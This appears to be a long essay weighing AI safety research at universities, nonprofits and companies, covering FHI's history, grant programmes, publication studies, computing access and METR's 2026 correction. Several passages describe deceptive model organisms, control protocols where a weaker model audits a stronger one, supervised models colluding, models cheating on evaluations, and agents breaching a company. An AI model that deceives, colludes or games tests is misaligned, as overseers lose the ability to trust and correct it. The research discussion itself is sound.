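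Her historical parallel is the US military during the Cold War, which she says shaped what academics studied and punished those who dissented. This seems to fit AI better than tobacco does in one respect, because the military wanted the research it paid for to succeed, as AI companies do. The resulting bias would show up more in which questions a generation of researchers considers worth asking than in false conclusions.

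Whittaker also accuses companies of promoting their weakest critics. In a passage that Casilli, a professor at Télécom Paris, shared on a mailing list, she complains about AI ethics institutions that take the industry's present form for granted and discuss its power as an abstract question of governance. She is equally scornful of "bias bounties", which present discrimination as a bug for engineers to fix. One could make a similar charge against safety nonprofits that help companies test models without asking whether anyone should build them.

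If Whittaker is right, the field gave up less independence by leaving universities than defenders of universities suppose. A researcher who moved from a department that relied on Google's computers to a nonprofit with private donors may have gained independence. Her argument would count against such moves only if universities would have been harder for industry to capture had the people who left stayed. That is plausible for a few prominent professors, but less so for a 25-year-old engineer.

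### Other disciplines and longer studies

Universities also employ people whom AI companies and safety nonprofits mostly don't. Nithya Ruff chairs the board of the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. In *From Campus to Community Part 3* (Ruff, 2026), she argues that AI affects law, medicine and economics, and that the experts in those subjects work in universities. She also thinks that safety research needs a horizon of five to ten years, which companies reporting earnings every quarter can't sustain. Regulators, she adds, have no reason to trust a grade that a vendor gives itself. She points out that academics created several tests now used worldwide, including GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks.

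She has in mind studies that would follow a deployed system for years to learn how it affects its users. One might track whether patients who ask a chatbot for medical advice end up healthier or sicker than those who don't. Such a study needs doctors and statisticians more than access to a model's parameters. It is also unlikely to appeal to a donor who expects dangerous systems within five years and wants results before then.

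That donor has a point, because a ten-year study of a 2026 model will report on a system that nobody uses any more. But the study would still show how people come to depend on AI advice, and later models won't necessarily change that. The objection is stronger for research on controlling the models themselves, because the methods may be obsolete before the study is finished.

Universities' range of expertise counts against outside work only if nonprofits can't get the same expertise. Nonprofits can hire a lawyer or an economist, but a university has whole departments of them, along with medical schools and hospitals. Those departments may not work with the computer scientists, though. Klyman and colleagues want universities to reward collaboration when they award tenure, which suggests that at present they often don't. Long studies also need stable funding, and Ruff herself says that US federal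 research agencies are under more pressure than they have been for decades. She proposes that foundations bring universities and companies together, an arrangement in which her own foundation would have an obvious role.

### Dividing the work

Few of these academics want to bring all safety research back to universities. Someone could accept most of their worries and still think each setting should do what it does best. Companies would test their largest models, nonprofits would take on engineering projects too big for a professor, and universities would explore unfashionable ideas and check everyone else's claims. On this view, the field is worse off because universities are too weak to do their share, and closing a nonprofit wouldn't help.

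*The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) offers some historical support. In AI papers from 1995 to 2020, academic teams combined ideas in more unusual ways, while industry teams attracted more citations.

People who favour dividing the work disagree about the universities' share. Chesterman and Loy say that universities cannot compete at the frontier and shouldn't try. They want universities to judge the quality of research, keep records of where data came from and how developers trained their models, and audit the models that scientists use. Klyman and colleagues want academia to play a leading role in developing frontier AI.

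The more modest plan may not be practical. Brookings' *What should be done about the growing influence of industry in AI* argues that basic and applied AI research are too close together for universities to do one and companies the other. Its example is the transformer, the neural-network design behind ChatGPT, which Google researchers invented as basic research in 2017 and companies put into their models almost immediately. Safety research may be similar, because an experiment that explains why a model deceives people may also show its developer how to train the next one. If so, universities that gave up cutting-edge work would soon find it hard to judge other people's research.

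Universities are short of resources. Klyman and colleagues report that in the same week of 2024, Princeton announced it would buy 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips and Meta announced it would buy 350,000. New AI PhDs were equally likely to go into academia or industry in 2011, but by 2020 nearly 70% chose industry.

Outside safety research is to blame for this only if it takes people or money that universities would otherwise have had. It can't explain the general drain to industry, because a few hundred safety researchers are a tiny part of that drain and the companies would have hired AI graduates anyway. Within AI safety, though, the effect could be considerable. If half of the 259 people McAleese lists under nonprofits had found university posts instead, university groups would have roughly doubled in size.

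### Academic freedom without access

Freedom to publish helps a professor much less if she can't examine the model she wants to write about. Most people who make the case for universities admit this. Abdalla and Abdalla say critical work is nearly impossible unless companies grant access to systems they protect as trade secrets, and that needing this access pushes academics into conflicts of interest they ought to avoid. Tobacco research differed in this way too, because epidemiologists could study smokers without a cigarette company's permission. Whittaker wrote on social media that academics who can't afford the full price of computing power get it cheaply by tying themselves to a large company.

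Bagchi is more relaxed. He is grateful for open-weight models such as Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Mistral's models, and points out that fine-tuning one costs a fraction of what training it did. Chesterman and Loy are warier of models released without their training data. An academic who finds a flaw in such a model may be unable to trace its cause. The supply of open-weight models also depends on companies continuing to give them away.

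The objection supports only the case for working at companies, and only partly, because an employee who can examine a model's internals may not be free to publish the findings. The public needs someone who can do both. Even then, as Bagchi says, a published fix usually has little effect until company engineers build it into the model.

Klyman and colleagues want governments to pay for shared computing facilities and to help academics use companies' computers and datasets. Whittaker objects that such schemes amount to governments paying large technology companies for access to their resources, which would strengthen the companies' control. Her objection is weaker against the remedy Abdalla and Abdalla prefer, a law requiring companies to let unaffiliated academics examine their systems. Under such a law, a company could not withdraw access from a professor whose findings it disliked.

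## Would universities have taken up the neglected problems?

Universities employed some of the first people to work on AI risk. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the philosopher Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford, hired a technical AI safety researcher in 2011, four years before OpenAI was founded. But FHI spent its last years at odds with the faculty that housed it.

### Nineteen years at Oxford

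*Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is a history of the institute by one of its longest-serving researchers. Sandberg warns that it is neither complete nor unbiased, and the philosophy faculty, which it portrays unfavorably, would presumably dispute some of it.

He finds it surprising that the institute started at all. Academic funders prefer research that already has prestige, a track record and a clear place in an existing discipline, and FHI's questions about humanity's long-term future had none of these. It opened because one donor, James Martin, paid for it and advocated for it when he visited Oxford. Martin's funding, which came through an Oxford school named after him, totalled £1.3 million up to 2012.

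In its early years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, and it still had to seek money from ordinary funders. Its first big project, from 2006 to 2008, was an EU-funded study of the ethics of human enhancement. The researchers wrote the reports the EU had paid for and tried to keep some time for the questions they cared about. Staff felt strong pressure to produce papers that were "academically legible", and academics from outside the institute sat on the panels that chose new researchers. The institute published 40 journal papers in under two years, some probably just to satisfy a grant. Sandberg quotes an old complaint that the less relevant papers might put off private donors, which would have left the institute even more dependent on the grants that funded those papers.

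AI became a main subject at FHI almost by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book about threats to humanity's survival, and its chapter on AI grew into a separate book, the 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*. FHI researchers also worked on AI systems that would accept correction or interruption, and modelled how a race between developers could tempt them to neglect safety. When AI specialists doubted that this work was scientific, FHI members began publishing regularly at AI conferences, which Sandberg thinks helped make technical safety research credible. The pressure to write for academics had wasted some of the institute's time in its early years, but it was probably useful here.

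After *Superintelligence*, funding no longer limited FHI. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave it £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant came from what was then the largest donation in the philosophy faculty's history. The staff grew to about 40. In 2020 the faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3 million went unspent. The AI governance team, which had become FHI's largest, left in 2021 to form the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it wouldn't renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed in April 2024.

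The hiring freeze is strong evidence for the defenders of outside research, because it bears on the obvious alternative of funding the research inside a university. A donor gave a university a large sum for unfashionable research, with few conditions, and the institute couldn't spend it. Sandberg's other complaints, such as the 308 emails it took to get one small grant into the institute's account, are mostly about speed. A hiring freeze is worse than a delay, because researchers who leave aren't replaced.

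He blames FHI as well as Oxford. He admits that the institute made too little effort to stay on good terms with its faculty, and that it several times misjudged how other parts of the university would take its messages. It also handled its growth badly, since the informal habits of a small group don't work for 40 people. More diplomatic managers might have kept it open. Some of the trouble also came from being in a philosophy faculty. FHI found it nearly impossible to appoint senior people from other disciplines there, including computer scientists, whom a computer science department could have hired.

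### Berkeley and the 2015 grants

CHAI's founder, Stuart Russell, belonged to a computer science department. He already knew the Oxford group because he had given the keynote at a conference FHI hosted in 2013. He and three Berkeley colleagues developed cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a good example of alignment research from a mainstream department. AI agents usually pursue a goal fixed by their designers. Under the Berkeley method, the agent tries to do what a person wants but starts out unsure what that is, so it has a reason to ask questions, watch what the person does and accept correction. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) lists the method among those that might make AI systems less inclined to seek power.

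Stuart Russell's career shows that a senior professor could work on alignment without leaving his university. It is weaker evidence about junior academics, who had no tenure to protect them when most of their colleagues thought the subject was fringe.

A better test of what ordinary academics would do came in 2015. That January, the Future of Life Institute, a Boston nonprofit, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico, after which Elon Musk promised it $10 million for research. The institute then invited proposals for making AI "robust and beneficial" and published a document on research priorities, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*. Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. By July the institute had chosen 37 teams to share about $7 million, according to Kumar's *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (2015). There were almost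 300 applicants according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015), and more than 300 according to Carrier Management (2015).

The grant money went largely to academics. Recipients included groups from Carnegie Mellon University and, according to the Future of Life Institute (2015), the established AI professors Manuela Veloso and Thomas Dietterich. FHI's researchers received $1.8 million, about a quarter of the total. The average grant was about $190,000 for up to three years, enough to fund a postdoc or a couple of doctoral students but not a new institute.

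Around 300 teams wrote proposals within a few months of the first serious offer of money. This counts against the idea that academics would have refused paid work on AI safety, and suggests that a shortage of grants caused much of the neglect before 2015. Steven Byrnes's worry about relabelling applies here, though, because an academic who already works on explaining a model's decisions can easily describe that as safety research. Engadget mentions a winning project on AI systems that explain their decisions to humans and another on keeping intelligent weapons under human control, and people would probably have studied both topics without the grants.

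It is hard to trace what the grants achieved. One of the smallest went to AI Impacts, a group outside the universities that studies how AI is likely to develop. *New funding for AI Impacts* (Grace, 2015) reports that the group received $49,310, enough to keep a part-time researcher for another year. In 2017 Katja Grace, working with colleagues at FHI, led a survey of AI experts that Sandberg calls much-cited. A good return on one small grant doesn't tell us much about the other 36.

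The 2015 grants also don't show that universities would have acted alone, only that academics were willing to do the research once other people had made it respectable and paid for it. A nonprofit wrote the list of priorities, and private donors provided the money. The applications arrived a year after *Superintelligence* had made the subject famous, and Bostrom wrote that book at a university but with a donor's protection.

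### Counting everyone else in academia

FHI and CHAI set out to make advanced AI safe. Thousands of other academics work on related problems for their own reasons. Gavin Leech argued in *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* (2020) that the safety community had overlooked them. He quotes a 2018 tally that put the whole field at $9.09 million but left out anyone who worked on verification or transparency for other reasons. Leech declared a conflict of interest because he was a doctoral student.

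He compared academia with what he called "EA safety", the work of people in or near effective altruism. That group was tiny. A review of the research published in 2019 covered about 110 researchers, most of them in or close to the movement, whereas Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists worked on AI. To find what share of their work was relevant, he used this formula:

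SR = (C × CS × SL) + (S × SL)

C is the share of AI research that goes into making systems more capable, and S is the share that goes into short-term safety, such as making an image classifier harder to fool. CS is the share of capabilities research that also helps with short-term safety. SL is the share of short-term safety research that also helps with long-term safety, meaning the control of extremely advanced AI. Leech then cut the result by 80%, on the deliberately harsh assumption that an hour of adjacent research is worth a fifth of an hour aimed directly at the problem.

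Nobody knows these proportions, and Leech told readers to put in their own. Suppose, purely for illustration, that C is 90%, S is 5%, and CS and SL are both 10%. Then SR is 1.4%, and 1.4% of 84,000 academics is 1,176 people. After the 80% discount they are worth 235 dedicated safety researchers, about twice as many as the 110 in the review. The answer changes quickly with a harsher discount:

| Discount for work not aimed at the problem | Academia's contribution, in dedicated researchers | Compared with 110 |
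|---|---|---|
| 80% | 235 | 2.1 times as large |
| 90% | 118 | About equal |
| 96% | 47 | Less than half |
| 98% | 24 | About a fifth |

The 98% figure comes from a commenter called Vojta, who was very unsure how much less useful people's research becomes if they don't know about the larger danger. He thought the loss might be only 10%, but wouldn't have been too surprised by 98%. Academia gets 45 times as much credit if the loss is 10% as it does if the loss is 98%.

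SL matters just as much because it multiplies both halves of the formula. Leech acknowledged that if methods for making today's systems safe don't work on far more capable ones, SL is close to zero and so is academia's contribution, however many academics there are.

The most substantial reply came from a commenter whom others in the discussion call Buck. He gave something like a 30% chance that Leech was roughly right about the relative contributions. He guessed that EA safety had done about 70% of the work, weighted by value. With the illustrative figures above, that implies a discount of 96%. He thought alignment probably needs really focused attention, and that people trying to do something else won't help much with its core problems.

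Buck also used Leech's own examples against him. Leech had listed useful ideas from two decades of academic work, including adversarial training, in which a model learns from inputs designed to fool it. He had then named two ideas from EA safety in 2019 that he considered more significant than any of them. Another commenter suggested looking at the winners of the 2015 grants, a $7 million programme, and described several of them as academics outside effective altruism who had done "some research in fields potentially relevant" to safety.

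But Leech and Buck weren't comparing universities with other settings. Leech counted FHI and CHAI as EA safety, and guessed that perhaps a third of EA safety took place in universities. One of the two ideas from 2019 that he considered outstanding was Eric Drexler's proposal, written at FHI, for a range of AI services in place of a single system with its own goals. If universities did a third of Buck's 70% and nearly all of the other 30%, they did about half of the valuable work. This calculation is rough because it treats Leech's guess about the amount of research as a guess about its value, and because companies did some of the 30%. Buck's figure still seems to be evidence in favor of research by people who care specifically about advanced AI, but many of those people had university jobs in 2020.

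One commenter pointed out that almost any cause looks less neglected when counted this way, since huge numbers of academics study animals and nobody concludes that animal welfare gets enough attention. Another thought that most mainstream AI research either speeds up capabilities or doesn't change the balance between capabilities and safety, while EA safety research almost always favours safety. Leech agreed that safety research was still extremely small compared with capabilities research. He later decided of his post that "the numbers are wrong and the argument is sound". That seems fair if the argument is only that academia's contribution wasn't negligible.

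### What universities and companies publish

Leech also predicted that academics would do more safety research as the subject gained prestige, and might eventually do far more than effective altruists. For *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI published in the years that followed, between January 2020 and March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington). With the help of a language model, they identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability.

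The universities wrote 795 of the safety papers and the companies 383. Many papers have authors from several institutions, so Strauss and colleagues also credited each institution only for its share of a paper's authors, which reduced the totals to 438 and 255. Safety papers made up a slightly larger part of the companies' output, at 16% compared with 12% for the universities.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety work than any of the six universities. Most of the companies' citations were for work on alignment and testing models, the two subjects companies increasingly focus on. The true gap is probably wider, because the dataset left out an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions that had about 13,000 citations.

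Citations are a poor measure of value here. People who use or imitate a popular OpenAI model will cite the paper that explains how OpenAI trained it, even if they have no interest in safety. But a paper that warns of an unfashionable danger may have few citations because the danger is neglected.

By contrast, Strauss and colleagues found that academics now do almost all the research on ethics and bias. This means work on systematic and unjustified errors, such as a model that ranks job applicants differently by race or gives worse medical advice to some groups of patients. Universities also wrote most of the papers on particular dangers in everyday use. They published 53 papers on misinformation and companies published 8, whereas in generative AI research as a whole universities published a little over twice as much as companies. But academics have not covered this area well. Only 6% of their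 papers dealt with high-risk uses and harms of this kind, compared with 4% of company papers. None of the 22 university and company papers on how models influence people's behaviour examined addiction or the relationships people form with chatbots.

The authors blame commercial incentives and an ideology of existential risk that they think has spread from companies to universities through centres such as CHAI. Their choice of topics reflects this view. Someone who expects AI to escape human control might be pleased that so many citations went to alignment.

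The study doesn't count nonprofits, which is a large gap when comparing universities with outside organisations. Redwood Research and METR appear only where their staff wrote papers with somebody at one of the eleven institutions. The study also covers only six universities, all American, which is a small sample of academia. It leaves out Oxford, Cambridge, Montreal and all of China, where universities do most of the safety research. It searched for terms such as "language model" and "GPT", which would miss much of FHI's theoretical work. Its data begin in 2020, when safety was already becoming respectable, so they can show what academics chose to study after others had started work on the subject, but not whether academics would have started it themselves.

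### Research that companies have little reason to do

Delaney and colleagues used a narrower definition than Strauss and colleagues, counting only technical research on preventing large-scale accidents and misuse. They found 80 such papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted these by approach, then asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation or make its products more useful.

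Four approaches accounted for 69 of the 80 papers. Better use of human feedback in training had the most, with 31. This began as safety research but also makes chatbots far more helpful, so companies would have good reason to do it even if they didn't care about safety. Mechanistic interpretability had 19 papers, robustness (making models behave acceptably on unusual inputs) had 10, and safety evaluations had 9.

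Delaney and colleagues identified three approaches that had few or no papers and that companies were unlikely to find much more attractive later. One was "model organisms" of misalignment, which had only one paper. Just as biologists experiment on mice when they can't experiment on people, AI researchers can deliberately build a small model that deceives its users, then test whether safety training removes the deception. A company might worry that this research would attract bad headlines, give regulators a reason to act, or create liability by proving that the company knew of a flaw.

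Another neglected problem was multi-agent safety, the study of what happens when AI systems interact. Two models might cooperate in ways their developers don't want, for instance when one is supposed to supervise the other. If several companies' systems cause an accident together, it may be unclear whose fault it was, so no company has a strong reason to prevent it. The search found no papers on multi-agent safety. Strauss and colleagues, using a different method, also found that companies had published very little on the safety of AI agents.

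The last was safety by design, the search for kinds of AI that are easier to prove safe than today's neural networks. It had two papers. The research may take many years, and the first results may be less capable than existing products. Bengio's plan for Scientist AI has a similar aim, and he chose a nonprofit to pursue it.

This analysis of incentives is plausible but not very reliable as a forecast. Anthropic's researchers pioneered model organisms, even though by the report's reasoning they shouldn't have wanted to. The search missed relevant Google DeepMind work on groups of AI agents, partly because it was limited to papers with certain words in the title and a first author at the company. Companies also keep some safety research private, sometimes for good reasons, since a paper about a model's defences could help an attacker. Incentives also change. Since OpenAI's agents breached Hugging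 Face in 2026, OpenAI presumably has a much stronger reason to study how its agents behave together.

AI control, another approach with no company papers, best supports the case for nonprofits. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper presented as control research, and it came from Redwood. One control method uses a weaker model, which researchers can assume is safe, to check a stronger model's code for hidden weaknesses. An academic could have had this idea, but as of 2024, apparently no academic or company had presented their work as control research, although some had used similar techniques for other purposes. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising.

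### What each setting leaves out

Universities seem to have neglected research on AI systems that didn't exist yet, especially research that belonged to no established discipline. They would probably have taken up much of the technical work eventually, judging by the rush of applications in 2015. Outside donors and organisations brought that work forward, perhaps by several years, and supplied much of the early money and many of the research questions. Universities seem less likely to have supported something as unusual as FHI without a donor, since Oxford struggled to support it even when it had donor funding.

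This reason for working outside universities has weakened. Naomi Saphra, the Harvard researcher, told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments and that academia has no shortage of students. A doctoral student who wants to study deception in language models no longer needs to leave to be taken seriously. Someone who wants to spend years on a theory with no experiments might still need to, but nonprofits have also become less willing to pursue such work. Delaney and colleagues note that MIRI, long the main center for attempts to define ideas such as agency mathematically, moved away from that work because it doubted it would produce results in time.

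Companies publish little research on how their products affect people after release, and little long-term or embarrassing research that won't improve the next model. Universities do more of the first kind, but still not much. Nonprofits can do the second kind if their donors agree.

The evidence is weakest on what nonprofits neglect, because neither study of publications counted them. Their donors mostly worry about catastrophe, so nonprofits are unlikely to do much of the research on bias or medical advice that companies have left to academics. They also depend on what a few funders find promising. One commenter on Leech's post, who was putting medical AI into hospitals, complained that effective altruist donors were spending too much on making current kinds of AI reliable, which businesses had to do anyway, and too little on theory.

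Another commenter in that discussion explained that such gaps matter when safety needs both of two methods, because progress on one can't make up for neglect of the other. If both methods do the same job, researchers can safely ignore one. Work on multi-agent safety probably has no substitute, because a model that behaves well alone may still cause harm when thousands of copies work together.

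## How much faster is research outside universities?

Defenders of outside research think that nonprofits and companies take up neglected problems and would also finish the same project sooner than a university. Any project has to get money, hire people, obtain computing power, run experiments and make the results public, and the difference in speed could be large at one stage and tiny at the next. Nobody seems to have timed matched projects at universities, nonprofits and companies, so the comparison relies on a few measurements and many anecdotes.

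### Money and staff

One example of university slowness comes from FHI, the Oxford institute that closed in 2024. A funder had awarded FHI a small grant and the university had approved it, but according to Sandberg, it took another 308 emails to move the money into an account within the philosophy faculty so that it could be spent. One of FHI's administrators jokingly defined one "Oxford" as the work of reading and writing 308 emails, which is about 26 hours at five minutes an email.

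An email count measures effort but is a poor measure of delay, since 308 emails could take three weeks or most of a year. The count also comes from one grant, at an institute that was on bad terms with its faculty. But the paperwork there was bad enough to make people leave. Sandberg says the governance team left in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions.

There are better figures on how hard it is to get a grant. Allen and Taufer (2026), in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?*, report that the US National Science Foundation made about 20% fewer new grants in fiscal year 2025, although its total funding held steady. The share of proposals it funded fell from 26% to 19%. If every proposal had the same independent chance, an academic would now have to write about five on average to get one grant, up from about four. Each proposal needs a budget, a data plan and often collaborators, and the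 overheads that funders pay to universities don't cover the time spent on failed proposals. These figures cover all the sciences the agency funds, so the odds for AI safety proposals could differ.

Nonprofits also spend time asking for money, but comparable figures for how long their donors take are hard to find. Private grants can be slow. The Future of Life Institute, for example, took about six months to award its 2015 grants. Some government programmes move quickly, at least at the application stage. Allen and Taufer mention a $293 million US Department of Energy programme for AI in science that opened in March 2026 with a first deadline about six weeks later. They worry that such deadlines favour institutions that already have a team and the administrators to help it apply.

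Nonprofits' speed advantage may come largely from the kind of grant they receive. An organisation with several years of unrestricted funding can start a new project without asking anyone, while a professor whose grants each pay for a stated project has to apply again. Unrestricted money gave FHI the same freedom until the hiring freeze. A company's safety team doesn't apply for grants, but it has to persuade managers who may prefer to spend the money on a product.

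Universities probably lose the most time in hiring, but the evidence is almost entirely anecdotal. Doctoral students usually start in the autumn, so a professor who wins a grant in the winter may wait most of a year for one. Sandberg says FHI couldn't hire anyone without a conventional academic background, which in practice meant postdocs from elite universities. Dismissing someone was "basically impossible", so the institute offered contracts of two or three years and extended only about 30% of them. A nonprofit or a company can make an offer whenever it finds the right person. It can also take more chances on unusual candidates if it can dismiss those who don't work out.

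### Computing power

Academics often complain about limited computing power. *$100K or 100 Days* (2024) reports an April 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which the typical respondent could use four GPUs for days at a time. One respondent said the wait for GPUs could be two or three days, and another said it was much longer near deadlines. A single wait hardly matters in a project that lasts months, but if a project needs 20 experiments that each depend on the result of the one before, a two-day wait for each adds 40 days.

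Cloud providers rent GPUs to anyone who can pay, but Allen and Taufer cite a 2024 survey in which 85% of academic AI researchers had no budget for this. A nonprofit with enough money can rent GPUs instead of waiting in a queue. Company researchers work closest to the largest supply of GPUs, but they compete for it with the people building the next model. Even a promised share is unreliable, as shown by OpenAI's promise of a fifth of its computing power to a safety team.

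It is less clear that the shortage slows a typical project. Hao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research*, examined 5,889 papers on large general-purpose models that eight leading conferences accepted between 2022 and 2024. The median paper used four GPUs, as many as the typical academic in the other survey already had. They found no strong link between computing power and whether the researchers worked in academia or industry. *Resource Democratization* describes a survey of more than 500 AI researchers, who worried more about finding talent and data than about computing power. Academics and industry researchers gave much the same answers.

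These results share a weakness, because people don't usually start projects they can't finish. A professor with four GPUs will choose a question that four GPUs can answer, and the experiment she never considered won't be counted as a delay. Hao and colleagues' sample also includes some enormous projects, which raise the mean to 46 GPUs per paper. Few papers report their hardware, and when the researchers asked authors, nearly half of those who had reported a number of GPUs had used more.

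Universities also differ greatly from one another. *The De-democratization of AI* (Ahmed and Wahed, 2020) estimated how many papers each group of universities would have published at AI conferences if deep learning, which depends on GPUs, had not taken off in 2012. The world's top 50 universities published about 40 more papers per conference each year than this estimate, while those ranked between 201 and 300 published 14 fewer. So a safety group at Berkeley may be at little disadvantage compared with a nearby nonprofit, while a group at a less wealthy university could be far behind both.

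Public computing facilities help somewhat. A US pilot programme for sharing AI computing resources supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million to set up a permanent operations centre. But between 2014 and 2023, 71% of the users of the country's shared computing resources were at its best-funded research universities, so this help has mostly gone to places that were already fairly well equipped.

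### Running the experiment and publishing it

METR, the nonprofit evaluator, is unusually specific about how long its work takes. It measures the difficulty of the software tasks an AI system can complete by how long they take a human expert. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an evaluation consists of about 1,000 runs, which in theory should take about a day, but in practice the whole process takes at least one to two weeks. Staff have to connect the new model to their software, adjust its tools on a small set of practice tasks, restart runs when something breaks, and check whether the model got a high score by cheating.

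By comparison, the median project in Hao and colleagues' survey, whose respondents were mostly academics, took 123 days. METR was repeating a test it had already spent a long time building, while the survey respondents were doing new research, so the comparison doesn't show that nonprofits are ten times faster. Being a nonprofit does give METR a salaried team that can maintain the test and run it on one model after another, without anyone needing to produce a thesis from it. Even so, METR can't keep up with every release, and as of May 2026 it had no estimates for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Grok 4.3.

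Marius Hobbhahn's complaint about three-month waits at conferences concerns the stage after a paper is finished, and his figure comes from a remark in an interview rather than a measurement. Academics rarely make their readers wait that long, though three months would be a serious delay after a 123-day project. Transformer reports that machine-learning researchers of all kinds post their papers on preprint servers before peer review is over, and Adam Gleave told the magazine that people have usually already seen a conference's big papers on Twitter. A university group can therefore publish a result on the day it finishes the paper, just as a nonprofit can.

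Nonprofit researchers can save some time by not writing a paper. Some told David Krueger that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers or were too busy. ARC's Jacob Hilton said that someone who expects human-level AI within two years might feel there is no time for writing. A forum post is quicker to write, but readers may have to work out exactly what the experiment was. Company researchers may need to get through an internal review before posting anything.

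Much academic work on AI is out of date when it appears, even if preprints have nearly eliminated the publication delay. In medicine, Bin Tareaf and colleagues found in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) that by the second quarter of 2026, the newest model a study named was on average about 18 months old when the study came out. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), a smaller audit of 40 hand-picked records, gives a typical age of about nine months.

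Slow journals are only part of the reason. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) examined 12,668 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning. It compared the strongest model in each paper with the strongest one publicly available at the time of the test. The median paper was already 10.45 points behind on an index of AI capabilities, somewhat more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. Gringras and Salahshoor estimated most of the test dates, and if their estimates were too late, this figure would include some of the publication delay. Among the 746 papers that stated the date, the gap was only 3.52 points.

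So these academics were probably using older or cheaper models from the start, and a faster journal wouldn't have changed that. Gringras and Salahshoor don't know why the academics chose those models, but it could be cost, lack of access, or habit. None of this is safety research, and there is no matching sample of nonprofit papers, so the findings are weak evidence about how a university safety group compares with METR or Apollo.

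The gap in speed seems to depend mostly on what a university group already has. A professor with money, staff and a question that needs only four GPUs might take a few weeks longer than a nonprofit. If she first has to win a grant and recruit a student, she could easily lose a year or more, though a nonprofit that had to find a new donor might lose much of that year too.

### What speed bought

An early result is worth more than a late one if somebody uses it to make a better decision. Showing this requires evidence that a company or government relied on the result, that it would have decided differently without it, and that a slower group would have produced it too late. It is surprisingly hard to find AI safety research that clearly meets all three conditions.

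METR's estimates are a plausible place to look for a case where faster research delayed a product or led to a new regulation, because so many people follow them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), a METR employee revisits predictions about AI progress that she made on January 14, when the best model METR had measured could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer around five hours. A month later, she thought her forecasts for software engineering were already much too conservative. Fast measurement can evidently help an expert notice an error within weeks. But neither her revised forecast nor METR's popularity is enough to show that the speed of its research affected a product or regulation.

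The clearest case of fast research reaching officials is a Covid forecasting project that researchers at FHI, a university institute, set up in 2020. Sandberg says it produced tailored analysis for officials from several governments and reached 10,000 users a day, but he doesn't name a decision that it changed. The researchers did this in the same year that the faculty froze FHI's hiring, which suggests that university researchers can move very quickly when they don't need to recruit anyone or wait for a grant.

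### METR's March 2026 correction

Publishing quickly also means publishing mistakes, and METR made one in its best-known work. Its headline number is the "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model should complete half the time. To estimate it, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a human time t, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. METR's staff meant to choose the h and β that best fitted the data. But as METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains, until March 3, 2026 their code also penalised large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat.

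The penalty affected the strongest models most. They succeed at most of METR's tasks, so there are few failures to show where their success rate drops to half, and a flatter curve reaches that point at a longer task length. Removing the penalty cut the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Claude Opus 4.6 was just under 12 hours. METR had published its original estimate for that model 11 days before the correction, and estimates for some other models had been public for months.

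By then the numbers had spread widely. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the original paper's main authors had said that the work had received a lot of attention and that many people overstated its precision.

There is some evidence of haste. *How to game the METR plot* points out that the leading models of 2025 had time horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. One of the paper's authors, commenting on *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, said the team had made roughly the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars. METR later added more, but METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that it had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the rest. A more patient team would have waited for better data, which would probably have made the March mistake smaller, because the penalty matters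 less when there are more results to fit. But waiting wouldn't have revealed the mistake.

METR's response looks much more like healthy correction. It recorded the change on its results page and listed it among its outputs in its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). The explanation it published 17 days after the fix also described bigger problems. Leaving out the publicly available tasks would cut the estimate for Opus 4.6 by another 40%, to about seven hours. Errors in the human times might be inflating the best models' results by a further 30% or so, though METR couldn't rule out anything from no effect to a 60% reduction. METR also publishes its code and data. An outsider reanalyzed them in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, and a statistician who works with METR replied that it was great to see other people testing the model.

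METR reported in a January note that time horizons had grown about sixfold in nine months, doubling roughly every three and a half months. At that rate, the 20% error equals about five weeks of progress. If METR had withheld its results for three months of peer review, the delay would have made the estimates less accurate on publication than the mistake did, and the referees might still have missed one extra term in the code. The uncertainty in METR's estimates was much larger than the mistake anyway, with error bars that often spanned a factor of two in each direction.

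This is a good defence of publishing fast, but a university group could have put the same estimates on a preprint server just as quickly. The defence also applies only to measurements that go out of date. If someone claims to have found a way to stop models from deceiving their users, spending three months checking the claim does relatively little harm, and a company that relies on a mistaken result could release a dangerous model before anyone publishes the correction.

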